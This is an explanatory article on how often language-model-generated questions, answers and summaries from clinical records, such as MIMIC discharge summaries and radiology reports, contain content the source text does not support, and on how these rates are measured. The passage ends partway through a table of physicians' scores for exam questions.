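# Ungrounded questions, answers and summaries generated from clinical records: how often the source text does not contain the answer, how that is measured and what reduces it

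## What it means for an answer to be in the record

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are used to write questions about a patient's medical record, answer questions from it and summarise it. In each task, the output can rely on information that the record does not contain. A generated question may have no answer in the record, an answer may add a dose that nobody wrote down, and a summary may mention an illness that appears in none of the notes. Researchers often call such invented details hallucinations.

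Whether an output is ungrounded depends on which text the model received. A patient's record is a collection of documents by different authors, and a model usually receives only some of them. The *source text* is the exact document or excerpt the model received.

### The documents

An *admission report* is a doctor's account of a patient on arrival at the hospital. It covers the complaint, past illnesses, regular medicines, allergies, habits such as smoking, the first examination and the plan.

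A *radiology report* is a radiologist's reading of a scan. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the four usual parts of a chest X-ray report: the indication (why a doctor asked for the scan), the comparison (earlier scans), the findings, and the impression (a short conclusion).

A *discharge summary* is a clinician's description of a hospital stay, written when the patient leaves. Researchers often work with two of its sections: the Brief Hospital Course, a narrative for other clinicians, and the Discharge Instructions, which address the patient. Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *EHRNoteQA* that clinicians go back to these summaries when a patient returns or moves to another team. A patient with several admissions has several summaries.

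A *consultation transcript* is a word-for-word record of what a doctor and a patient said to each other. Ambient scribes are products that turn the audio of a consultation into a draft clinical note, usually by generating the note from a transcript.

Privacy rules keep most of this text inside hospitals, so a large share of the research draws on one public collection. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, holds de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can use it after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. The first version covered just over 90 patients. MIMIC-III, from 2015, covers over 40,000, and MIMIC-IV covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic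 health record dataset*. The notes that accompany MIMIC-IV include 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024) reviewed the field up to September 2023 in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* and found that the most popular sources were MIMIC-III and n2c2, a set of notes from research competitions. Much of the useful information is also in free text. Past medical history, allergies and diagnostic findings appear only in MIMIC's discharge summaries and not in its tables, according to *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026).

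MIMIC has gaps that limit the information available to a model. De-identification software replaces names, places and other identifying details with three underscores, so a patient's age may be missing from a note but still appear in a separate table. The MIMIC-IV notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, without admission reports or daily progress notes. MIMIC-III has notes from intensive care but none from other wards or outpatient clinics. All of the data is in English and from one American centre, and *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) warns that results may not carry over to other languages, populations or health systems.

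### The three tasks

Hand-written question sets are scarce because writing them takes clinical expertise and privacy rules limit who can share them, so researchers have models write questions from records. In *Give me Some Hard Questions*, Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) had a model write questions about a document and then had a model search the document for each answer. If the search finds nothing, the question is unanswerable. Bai and colleagues wanted some unanswerable questions because doctors do ask for things a document does not contain, and systems need training in replying that the answer is not there. The physicians who wrote RadQA, a set of 3,074 questions about radiology reports, produced such questions naturally because they worked from the referral, which gives the reason for the scan, without seeing the radiologist's findings. An unanswerable question becomes a problem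 when whoever uses it assumes that it has an answer.

Answering questions from a record is different from answering general medical questions. A textbook explains how doctors treat adenomyosis, a disease of the womb, but only a patient's own notes show how her dose of nitroglycerin changed between two hospital stays. Without the right documents, even a model with excellent medical knowledge can only guess. Many systems are designed to avoid guessing by returning an *extractive answer*, a word-for-word quotation from the source text.

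Summaries are often written for a different reader than the source text. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied letters that explain a hospital stay to the patient. The letters averaged 113 words, and their source texts, the Brief Hospital Course sections, averaged 552. Because the letters use everyday language, many of their words appear nowhere in the source, so matching words cannot determine whether the source supports a statement.

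### One note and eight terms

The following invented note is an excerpt from a discharge summary.

> A 68-year-old woman came to the emergency department with three days of fever and cough. A chest X-ray showed an opacity in the right lower lobe. She received intravenous ceftriaxone and azithromycin, and her fever resolved by the second day. Her creatinine was 1.9 mg/dL on admission and 1.0 mg/dL at discharge. She went home on day four with oral antibiotics and instructions to repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks.

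An opacity is a pale patch on the image, ceftriaxone and azithromycin are antibiotics, and creatinine is a blood marker that rises when the kidneys work poorly.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Stated in the source text or following from it | "Her creatinine fell by 0.9 mg/dL." |
| Unanswerable question | A question whose answer the source text does not contain | "Does she smoke?" |
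| Ungrounded answer | An answer that states something the source text does not support, whether or not it is true of the patient | To "Which antibiotics did she receive in hospital?": "Ceftriaxone 2 g and azithromycin 500 mg daily." The note has the drugs but no doses. |
| False refusal | A reply that the record does not contain an answer when it does | To "When should she have another chest X-ray?": "The record does not say." |
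| Unsupported statement | The same failure as an ungrounded answer, in a summary or note | "She has a history of high blood pressure." |
| Contradiction | A statement that the source text shows to be false | "She still had a fever when she went home." |
| Omission | Relevant information in the source text that the output leaves out | A summary that never mentions the repeat X-ray |
| Clinical inference | A conclusion a clinician would draw from the source text although it is not written there | "She had pneumonia." |

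The ungrounded answer in the table is typical. The record answers the question and most of the reply is correct, but the reply adds doses that are usual for these drugs and not in the record. An extractive answer could not have included those doses because it only quotes the record. It could still have quoted the wrong passage, such as the one about the hospital antibiotics when the question was about the tablets the patient took home.

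The note never uses the word pneumonia, but it records fever, cough, an opacity and antibiotics, which leave a clinician little doubt about the diagnosis. The statement "Dehydration had strained her kidneys" requires a larger inference, because the creatinine values suggest a temporary kidney problem but nothing in the note indicates what caused it. Reviewers disagree about whether inferences like these count as errors.

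Published studies label errors in generated text differently. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) uses the common terms "intrinsic" hallucination for content that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" hallucination for content the source lacks. *CARE* (2026), which grades sentences in hospital-course summaries, labels both "unsupported", along with some omissions that change the clinical meaning. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) counts omissions as a type of hallucination. Two studies can therefore count different things when they report hallucination rates for the same summaries.

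### Absent is not the same as false

Whether a statement is grounded depends on the text the model was given, so it can change while the facts about the patient stay the same. Suppose a summary of the invented note adds that the woman smokes a pack a day. The note does not support this, but her admission report might, since these reports normally have a line on smoking. If it does, the statement would have been grounded had the model received both documents.

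Doctors' own summaries often contain statements that the source text does not support. Hegselmann and colleagues asked two sixth-year medical students working in a hospital to mark everything in 100 doctor-written patient letters that the Brief Hospital Course did not support. Of the 286 passages they marked, only 15 were contradictions. The doctors could have drawn on another part of the record, on something nobody documented, or on a change of plan just before the patient left, and Hegselmann and colleagues write that such passages "usually should not be regarded as errors". They still call them hallucinations, because a model trained on the letters learns to add similar details without a chart or bedside conversation to draw on.

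Some researchers use a separate label for statements that the record doesn't mention. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each statement in a hospital-course summary with the patient's notes and marks it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. The last two labels are hard to keep separate in practice. In the paper's worked example, the system marked a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as Not Supported and vomiting as Not Addressed, even though its reason for both was that the notes did not mention them.

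The more complete a source text is, the stronger the evidence that something it omits didn't happen. One section of a discharge summary leaves out most of what happened in a hospital stay, so the absence of any mention of smoking is weak evidence that the patient doesn't smoke. The full text of a telephone consultation is stronger evidence of what took place during the call. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found that two of the products had added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally be done at this point but was impossible. The resulting note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash, so the examination it recorded was false as well as missing from the source.

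A statement can also be fully grounded in the record but untrue of the patient, because records contain old medication lists and copied mistakes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* names noisy or outdated records as a limit on any system that checks text against them.

### What an absent fact can do to a patient

Clinicians generally assume that a diagnosis in a chart was written for a reason, and they extend that trust to unsupported statements, which are hard to spot because they tend to be plausible. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a comparison of consent documents written by models and by physicians, identifies the main risk as medically reasonable inferences that appear as established facts about the patient. Once in the chart, an unsupported statement can spread. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model add to real hospital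 notes a diagnosis that the record did not contain, worded as an open possibility, and other models summarise the stay. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the additions to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Omissions and false refusals cause harm that is harder to notice, as when the woman in the invented note never has her second X-ray because the summary her family doctor received did not mention it.

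### Units of counting

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which hallucination rates for medical summaries ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models, tasks and judges account for some of that range. The judge may be a clinician or an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Many automatic methods rely on an *entailment check*, which tests, usually with a model, whether a passage supports a given statement. The rate also depends a good deal on the denominator. The 1.47% figure matches one that Fox and colleagues cite from a study in which 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences, where it is a percentage of sentences.

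If ten summaries have ten sentences each and five of the hundred sentences are unsupported, the rate per sentence is 5%. The rate per document, meaning the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence, is 50% if the five sentences fall in different summaries and 10% if they all fall in one. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the unsupported sentences are distributed across the summaries.

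A question and a question-answer pair are also different units. Bai and colleagues had a model write five questions about each of 64 radiology reports, then look for the answers separately in the findings and in the impression, which produced 320 questions and 640 pairs. If an answer is in the impression but not in the findings, it counts as one answerable question when the unit is the question, and as one answerable and one unanswerable pair when the unit is the pair.

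Sentences can be split further into single claims. "She received intravenous ceftriaxone and azithromycin, and her fever resolved by the second day" makes at least three claims. If one is wrong, scoring by sentence counts the whole sentence as wrong, while scoring by claim counts only that claim. Chung and colleagues divided the same hospital-course narratives both ways and obtained 4,182 sentences or 9,108 claims. Unsupported text can also be measured in smaller units. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) describes doctor-written letters in which Hegselmann's annotators marked 2.86 unsupported passages per letter, or 7.33% of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one item.

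Counting errors requires a rule about duplicates. Fox and colleagues searched each scribe's note twelve times, mostly for one type of failure at a time, so a single mistake could turn up in more than one search. When a model grouped findings that one correction would fix, their 618 verified findings amounted to roughly 265 distinct errors. They report the share of notes with at least one verified failure as their main result because double counting cannot raise it.

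## Generated questions that the record cannot answer

A language model can write questions that a medical record does not answer, even when given the full record. How often this happens depends on the prompt, how much of the record the model receives and who judges whether an answer is missing. In December 2024, Bai and colleagues published figures from a question-writing pipeline run with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Both models date from spring 2024 and are several generations old, so current models may give different percentages with the same prompts.

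### The pipeline

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a small model to find answers in radiology reports, and they had a larger model produce the question-answer pairs for training in three steps:

1. The model condenses the report into a fixed form with five headings: symptoms, medical conditions, areas examined, medical history and diagnostic techniques. A heading with no information stays empty. This step is optional.
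2. The model writes questions that a medical professional would want a scan to answer. It works from the summary if there is one and otherwise from the report.
3. The model receives the report together with the questions. For each question it returns either a short quotation that answers it or the word "Unanswerable".

The prompts contain no instruction to generate unanswerable questions. The prompt for the answering step even discourages "Unanswerable" as a reply, instructing the model to make every effort to find an answer and to use that reply only after thorough consideration. Running all three steps on 64 reports with GPT-4o cost about $1.26.

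Models given a plain instruction to write questions often wrote ones that were too easy. If a report mentions "limited assessment for free air", a model may ask "What is the assessment of air?", which a system can answer by matching words. A doctor who has not read the report would be more likely to ask about a hole in the gut, which free air can indicate. Bai and colleagues therefore tried other instructions. One asked for a different opening word for each question, such as "is", "which" or "how". Another told the model to use no words from the report. About 54% of GPT-4o's questions still shared a word with the report under this second instruction, compared with 73% under the plain one.

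### How many questions had no answer

For comparison, Bai and colleagues used the physicians' questions in *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022). They had GPT-4o write three questions about each of 64 RadQA reports, to match the number the physicians had written. The table gives the results as percentages. Very common words such as "the" do not count as shared.

| Source of the questions | Unanswerable, shares words with the report | Unanswerable, shares none | All unanswerable | Answerable, shares none |
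|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3.7 | 23.0 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| Plain instruction | 15.6 | 22.4 | 38.0 | 4.2 |
| Plain instruction, increasingly random output | 19.8 | 20.3 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| Varied question openings | 22.4 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 3.9 |
| No words from the report | 10.9 | 25.5 | 36.4 | 20.3 |
| Summary, then plain instruction | 24.1 | 18.6 | 42.7 | 5.2 |
| Summary, then no words from the summary | 10.2 | 30.5 | 40.7 | 24.2 |

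GPT-4o had a higher share of unanswerable questions than the physicians under every method. Most of the difference is in questions that reuse the report's words but that the report does not answer. In one case, the report mentioned air under the patient's skin, and GPT-4o asked whether the air meant there was a problem with a feeding tube, which the report did not discuss.

The comparison is weakened by a difference in labeling: physicians decided whether their own questions were answerable, while the labels for the generated questions came from GPT-4o's answering step. Bai and colleagues report no human check of those labels. They tested GPT-4o on RadQA's physician-written questions, where its answers agreed with the physicians' in 74.9% of cases, counting any overlap between the two quotations as agreement. Some of the disagreements may have been poorly chosen quotations and others mistakes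 about whether an answer existed, but the paper does not separate the two.

The percentages also appear to count each question twice, once for the findings and once for the impression, so 192 questions make 384 pairs. For example, 50.8% of questions with varied openings were answerable and shared words with the report. That matches 195 of 384, but no whole number out of 192 rounds to 50.8%.

Although 38.0% of question-section pairs have no answer, the share of questions with no answer anywhere in the report could be anything from zero to 38.0%. It would be zero if every question unanswered in one section were answered in the other, and 38.0% if every such question were unanswered in both. Bai and colleagues do not give the share per question.

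### The feeding-tube report

Bai and colleagues print one report with the questions from each method. The patient had had a stroke, had abdominal pain and was fed through a G-tube, which enters the stomach through the skin. The radiologist wrote that the tube had not moved since the previous scan, that there was still air under the skin and that the bowel gas looked normal. The patient was lying face up, which limited the assessment for free air.

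The physicians asked whether the feeding tube was open, whether there were abscesses below where it entered, and whether anything explained the tenderness around it. All three questions are reasonable for a patient with a feeding tube and a painful abdomen, but the report contains no answer to any of them.

Under the plain instruction, GPT-4o asked about the position of the tube, free air and the air under the skin. All three are in the report, and GPT-4o found a quotation for each. With the summary and the instruction to avoid its words, GPT-4o asked about perforation or obstruction of the gut, infection or inflammation, and the liver or gallbladder. It labelled the last two questions unanswerable. The questions changed partly because GPT-4o's summary listed the patient's conditions and the areas on the film but left out most of what the radiologist had said about them, so the questions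 came from a list of topics.

Some of the quotations that GPT-4o accepted as answers are doubtful. When instructed to vary the openings, it asked whether the tube was correctly placed and "functioning as intended", and answered with the sentence saying that the placement was unchanged. Unchanged placement does not show that the tube was in the right place to begin with, or that it worked. The physicians asked a very similar question, whether the tube was open, and marked it unanswerable. GPT-4o also asked about evidence of a perforation and quoted the phrase about limited assessment for free air, which explains why the scan could not settle the question. Physicians might have marked more of GPT-4o's questions unanswerable than it did, but one report cannot show how many more.

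### Questions written from the referral

The two physicians wrote their questions from the referral alone, so the questions often lack answers. Soni and colleagues asked them to write at least one question for each reason the ordering doctor gave for the scan. In one referral, the doctor asked the radiologist to check for heart failure and for effusions, which are collections of fluid around the lungs. The physicians asked about effusions directly and asked whether the heart had enlarged, because heart failure can enlarge it.

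Likewise, a doctor who orders a scan has a list of concerns but cannot know which of them the radiologist will mention. Hiding the findings also kept the physicians from reusing the wording of the findings in their questions. For example, the answer in the findings to "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?" is "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities", which shares no important word with the question. In a sample of 100 answerable RadQA questions, 73 required medical or general knowledge to connect the question to its answer.

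The physicians saw the whole report only after writing the questions. They then marked the shortest passage in each section that answered the question, or marked the question unanswerable. Of the 6,148 pairs in RadQA, 1,754 (28.5%) have no answer, which is close to the 26.7% in Bai and colleagues' sample.

The two physicians who annotated the questions sometimes disagreed about whether a report contained an answer. They worked independently before agreeing on a final version, and Soni and colleagues examined 100 questions on which the annotators had differed. In 27 of them, one annotator had marked a passage and the other had marked no answer. One such question was whether there was fluid in the interstitial spaces, the tissue between the air sacs of the lung. One annotator chose a passage about fluid around the lung, but they finally agreed that the report had no answer. Another question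 was whether an X-ray showed consolidated lungs, in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. The report mentioned only patchy opacities at the base of both lungs, but they finally agreed that this passage answered the question. In both cases the annotators had to decide how much clinical inference an answer could require.

### Earlier question sets

For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues asked medical students to imagine preparing for a patient's visit and showed them either a summary screen or a recent note instead of the full record. The students wrote 5,696 questions about 71 patients, each of which had to be potentially answerable from the record. Other students then searched the notes and answered 1,747 of the questions. Raghavan and colleagues do not say how many of the remaining questions anyone tried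 to answer, so some of those may be answerable.

The students at first disagreed about what counted as an answer. When asked whether a patient used a CPAP machine, which helps people breathe during sleep, one student answered "no" because the record didn't mention one, while another said the question had no answer. Raghavan and colleagues then wrote stricter guidelines and changed the search procedure. Agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

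Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) used the same 5,696 questions to build *emrQA*, a much larger set with no unanswerable questions. They combined the questions with others from physicians at the US Veterans Administration and replaced the medical details with blanks, so "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of |medication|?" This produced 680 templates, and a physician wrote a formal version of each one that specified what kind of information would answer it.

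A program then filled the blanks using clinical notes in which experts had labelled the drugs, doses, diseases and tests. If the experts had linked nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg, the program could write a question about the dose of nitroglycerin and return the line of the note that contained it. When the labels did not include the required information, as with "How much does the patient smoke?", the program produced a question but no question-answer pair. The 53% of question types that the labels could answer supplied all of the more than 400,000 question-answer pairs, so every pair is answerable by construction. A note can state how much a patient smokes even if nobody has labelled the sentence, so the other 47% is not a rate of unanswerable questions.

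MIMIC-QA, which Yue and colleagues released in 2021, covers 36 discharge summaries and also has only answerable questions. A model wrote 975 of the questions, which medical students checked. The students wrote another 312 after reading the summaries in full. Lehman, Lialin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, looked at 100 questions from each group and found that 96% of the model's and 54% of the students' were filled-in emrQA templates. They suspected that even the students had picked the answers before writing the questions.

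Bai and colleagues report that 98.8% of MIMIC-QA's questions share words with the source text, so testing on it favors questions that reuse the source's wording. Their instruction to avoid the report's words improved results on RadQA, but on MIMIC-QA it did no better than the plain instruction with GPT-4o and did worse with Llama 3.

Lehman and colleagues designed their own question set, DiSCQ, to avoid these limits. Ten medical experts, from senior students to practising doctors, read discharge summaries as if they were taking over the patient's care. They wrote down whatever they wanted to know, along with the words that prompted each question. Lehman and colleagues encouraged them to ask questions even if the record could not answer them. The experts wrote 2,029 questions about 114 summaries. Many are fragments such as "Maintenance medications?", prompted by a mention of an underactive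 thyroid.

DiSCQ came without answers, so Lehman and colleagues trained a model to search for them, first in the rest of the discharge summary and then in the patient's earlier notes. For the experts' questions, it found a full answer 7.5% of the time and a partial one 15% of the time. To find out whether the model had missed the answers or the record lacked them, they examined 50 questions for which reviewers had marked the retrieved answer invalid. The record contained answers to 18 of them (36%).

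The search had failed on all 50 of these questions, so the result does not give the share of unanswerable questions in DiSCQ. It shows how unreliable a failed search can be as evidence that an answer is missing. The search model was far weaker than GPT-4o and searched many documents rather than a single radiology report, so its error rate does not apply to Bai and colleagues' pipeline. But that pipeline relies on the same kind of evidence, because it counts a question as unanswerable when a model fails to find a quotation.

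### Training a model to decline

Bai and colleagues and Lehman and colleagues both want a question generator to produce some unanswerable questions for training. Lehman and colleagues also required that the sentence that prompted a good question not answer it. For example, asking "Did the patient have a fever?" is pointless if the sentence says that she did.

Bai and colleagues found that the mix of questions affects what a trained model learns. They trained BioClinRoBERTa, a small model pretrained on medical text, on 640 generated pairs and tested it on RadQA. On the same measure of answer overlap, it scored 70.8% when GPT-4o wrote the questions from the plain instruction and 76.8% when GPT-4o used the summary method with no shared words. With Llama 3 as the question writer, the same change raised the score from 61.7% to 74.2%. Removing the two radiology headings from the summary form lowered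 the Llama 3 score to 66.3% but hardly changed the GPT-4o score.

The improvement came from answerable questions. Among questions that shared no words with the report, the score rose from 55.6% to 72.6% on answerable ones and fell from 94.3% to 86.8% on unanswerable ones, though results varied between training runs. The proportions in the table of question types may explain why. Under the plain instruction, about 84% of the questions that shared no words with the report were unanswerable, so a model could do well in training by declining to answer whenever the words did not match. With the summary method, that share was about 56%, which made the shortcut less useful.

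Unanswerable questions that share words with the report were harder. The model trained on the summary method's questions scored 52.7% on them, so it answered nearly half of them when it should have declined. They made up only 7% of the RadQA test, but a user who has already read part of a report may ask more of them.

A model trained only on answerable questions may still decline to answer. When Soni and colleagues trained a model on emrQA alone and tested it on RadQA, it marked essentially every question unanswerable. The model had learned too little from the templates to assign high confidence to any passage, and the software marked questions unanswerable when confidence was low.

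Bai and colleagues also tested whether the generated questions or the generated answers were limiting their models' performance. They had GPT-4o answer the physicians' RadQA questions and trained models on those pairs as well. With fewer than 64 reports, the physicians' questions were clearly better for training. With 256 or more, GPT-4o's questions came close to matching them, provided that GPT-4o had written the answers in both cases. Training on the physicians' questions with the physicians' own answers still gave better results, even with all 803 training reports, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the best performance still requires answers from people. GPT-4o can answer "unanswerable", so its answers may be weaker partly because it misjudges which questions are answerable, as well as because it chooses quotations badly.

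### When a missing answer is a defect

A question meant to test someone's knowledge of a document needs an answer in that document. This applies to exam questions that a model writes from admission reports, and to questions that help patients understand their instructions for care at home. In *PaniniQA* (2023), Cai, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions about patients' home-care instructions. A chatbot asked the patient these questions and said whether the replies were right. One question was how cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, helps to treat a heart attack. The patient's instructions did not explain this.

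Thirty volunteers without medical training used several versions of the chatbot and then filled in blanks in the instructions from memory. They got 74.1% right after GPT-3.5's questions and 92.7% after a medical student's. Cai and colleagues report that many of GPT-3.5's questions were about things the instructions did not contain, but they do not give a rate. They suggest that this is one reason for its poor results. The physicians they interviewed also thought GPT-3.5 had asked about details that patients did not need.

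The physicians accepted some questions that the instructions did not answer. One asked how to look after a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The physicians said they would ask it themselves because it could encourage patients to take better care of their health. The question could start a conversation with a doctor, but a chatbot that has only the instructions to check the reply against has no sound basis for marking it right or wrong.

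The GPT-4 tutoring system in *EHRTutor* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tended to generate questions about a patient's job, habits or family history. These are sensible topics but often missing from discharge instructions, so Zhang and colleagues added a step to filter such questions out. They give the example of a question about allergies that the instructions could not verify. The instructions mentioned an allergy to aspirin, but the patient could have had others, and the system might tell a patient who correctly named a second allergy that the answer was wrong. They warn of the same error with symptoms, because the model may treat the symptoms in the instructions as the only ones the patient had.

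### Questions to take to a doctor

A question prompt list is a set of questions for a patient to take to an appointment, and it is meant to ask what the source text does not answer. Some systems that write clinical notes also ask the clinician about facts missing from the source text. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write question prompt lists for people who see their laboratory results online before a doctor has explained them. The source text was a profile of each patient's age, sex, ethnicity, test results, diagnoses and medicines, without clinical notes.

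The researchers generated 486 questions from nine profiles over three rounds. GPT-4o wrote 426, and a version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run on a local computer wrote the other 60. Three family physicians rated the questions, and the researchers revised the prompt between rounds. They told GPT-4o to focus on abnormal results and connect them to the patient's diagnoses and medicines, and they added examples of good and bad questions for the last round.

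In the first round, each physician rated the questions for one patient, and together they judged 114 of 126 clinically valid. They also noticed some invented connections, such as a question that linked insulin to levels of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. In the third round, all three rated the same 180 questions from GPT-4o. Two judged 97% and 100% valid, and the third judged 74% valid. The gap was wider for the three patients used to compare the models, where the third physician accepted 61% of GPT-4o's questions and 43% of Llama 3.2's, while the other two accepted at least 97% from either model. The share of invalid questions therefore depends mostly on which physician rates them. Clinical validity also differs from grounding, because a question can be faithful to the profile and still seem pointless to a doctor.

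He, Bhasuran and colleagues describe the ungrounded questions separately. Even in the third round, some questions mentioned conditions that were not in the patient's profile, with phrases such as "especially considering my diabetes?" Others suggested a test for vitamin D deficiency without a clear reason in the data. The researchers call these cases infrequent but do not say how many there were. They found no invented laboratory values. Another 134 adults rated 30 of the questions for clarity and usefulness. Those 30 were chosen largely from the questions the physicians had rated well, so the adults' ratings are of little use for judging the ungrounded ones.

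The two examples are different kinds of error. A patient can reasonably ask about vitamin D even if nothing in the profile points to a deficiency, and the doctor can say that a test is unnecessary. But the phrase about diabetes states a diagnosis as fact. For the woman with the cough and fever in the invented discharge note, "Could smoking have caused this?" would be a fair question for her doctor, although the note does not mention smoking. "Did my smoking cause this?" assumes that she smokes. Neither question can be answered from the note, but only the second adds an unsupported claim about her, and a count of unanswerable questions would not distinguish between them.

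## Answers written together with the questions

For many question sets, a model receives a record and writes both the questions and the answers. Most of the questions are answerable because the model can base them on facts in the record, but the answers can still be wrong. Researchers use these pairs to train and grade other models, so a wrong answer can introduce an error into a model or lower the score of a correct reply. Even with a stronger model, Bai and colleagues got better training results from physicians' answers than from GPT-4o's.

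### How an answerable question gets a bad answer

The invented discharge note about the woman with fever and cough contains the answer to "When should she have another chest X-ray?", but a model might write "In six weeks, at the outpatient clinic", adding a clinic that is not in the note. If asked how her creatinine changed, the model might write that the level fell from 1.9 to 1.0 after intravenous fluids. Doctors often give fluids to patients with a raised creatinine, but the note does not include them, so the model would be using general medical knowledge in place of the record.

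Other errors occur when the model misapplies or omits information that is in the record. If the model also received the summary of an earlier seven-day stay, it might answer a question about the latest stay by writing that the woman went home after seven days. A search of the source text would find the seven days, but in the wrong document. The model might also leave out azithromycin when asked which antibiotics she received in hospital.

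Models also add general knowledge when they write questions and answers in other subjects. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, checked 120 exam question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from textbooks and found 104 fully grounded and 111 correct. In one chemistry question, the model relied on a standard equation that was not in the textbook passage. The answer was correct, so the addition was harmless. General knowledge is riskier in an answer about a patient, who may not have received the standard dose, for example.

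### Incomplete lists in EHR-DS-QA

Kotschenreuther (2024), in *EHR-DS-QA*, used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to write 156,599 question-answer pairs from 21,466 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The pairs were meant to train models small enough to run on an ordinary hospital computer. Kotschenreuther prompted Llama 2 to keep strictly to the summary and to give complete, detailed answers. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and both versions were small, compressed ones that fitted on one graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

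A physician checked 506 of the pairs and marked 28 (5.5%) of them wrong. If the 506 were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 8%, but Kotschenreuther does not say how they were chosen.

For most questions, the physician accepted an answer only if it was both correct and complete. A list of ten medicines with one missing was wrong, as was an answer that mixed correct and invented details. When the summary did not contain the answer, the pair was valid if the model replied that the information was missing. For the invented note, "Does she smoke?" followed by "The record does not say" would pass.

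The 5.5% covers several kinds of error. Most were incomplete lists, often in answers to questions such as "What medications were prescribed upon discharge?" Some were false refusals, and invented information was rare. The physician's rule made any ungrounded answer wrong, so the 28 wrong answers include all the ungrounded ones, whose share must be lower than 5.5%. Kotschenreuther does not count them separately, but if more than half of the 28 were merely incomplete, at most 13 of the 506 answers (2.6%) were ungrounded.

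The rule also makes it impossible to tell how many questions were unanswerable, because it counts an unanswerable question with a correct refusal as a valid pair, just like an answerable question with a correct answer. Someone who wants only answerable questions would have to find and remove the refusals.

Accuracy was 94.8% for summaries of up to 3,000 tokens (418 of 441 pairs) and 92.3% for longer ones (60 of 65). Kotschenreuther attributes the difference to the greater complexity of long summaries, but the second sample is too small to be strong evidence. At the error rate for short summaries, 65 pairs would contain three or four errors, and the physician found five. The long summaries were also given to a different version of Llama 2, so the difference could come from the model.

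### Exam questions from admission reports

Doctors often base exam questions on real patients. In *The potential of LLMs in generating questions and answers with EHRs*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do the same. The article was published in July 2026, but the team had reported most of the results in October 2024 in *The Potential of LLMs in Medical Education* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024). The eight models, which included Baidu's ERNIE 4, Tencent's Hunyuan and Meta's Llama 3, are therefore about two years old.

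The researchers gave each model 30 admission reports of older Chinese patients with chronic diseases, along with sample questions written by medical experts. Each model wrote one open-ended question per report, for a total of 240. The researchers then selected 30 of these with the help of medical experts, and every model answered all 30. Three physicians with ten years of experience also wrote questions and answers from the same material.

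The researchers had used ChatGLM, one of the eight models in the test, to turn each patient's data into an admission report. If ChatGLM made a mistake, a question could be faithful to the report and still be wrong about the patient.

#### New words

Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of words in each output that did not appear in the input, which was 7.4% for questions and 68.8% for answers. The low figure for questions is unsurprising, since an exam question usually repeats the details of the case. A word that does not appear in the input can still be supported by it, so the figure for answers does not mean that the models invented two thirds of what they wrote.

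Like a patient letter, an exam answer can reword facts from the source, but it also has to explain things that no admission report contains. The sample answers were short, but the models added long discussions of causes, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the models' training. The models may also not have been given the admission report again when they wrote the answers. The published procedure describes prompts built from the exam question and sample question-answer pairs, and does not mention the report at this stage. Questions averaged 40.7 words and answers 138.5, so even if an average answer used every word of an average question once, about 70% of its words would not come from the question.

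A statement can also be ungrounded when all its words come from the source. "She went home on intravenous ceftriaxone" uses only words from the invented discharge note, so its share of new words is zero, but it contradicts the note, in which she goes home with oral antibiotics. In the exam study, the share of new words had no simple relationship with the reviewers' scores.

#### Scores and agreement

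Three other physicians scored the questions and answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the physicians' average scores and the range of averages across the eight models.

| What the reviewers scored | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | |
| Coherence | 4.13 | 3.80–4.43 |
| Enough key information | 3.67 | 2.90–3.57 |
| Correct information | 3.63 | 4.03–4.57 |
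| Professionalism | 3.90 | 3.50–4.07 |
| Total out of 20 | 15.33 | 14.30–16.47 |
| **Answers** | | |
| Coherence | 3.93 | 3.07–3.57 |
| Factual consistency | 3.60 | 3.07–3.60 |
| Evidence for statements | 3.53 | 3.07–3.60 |
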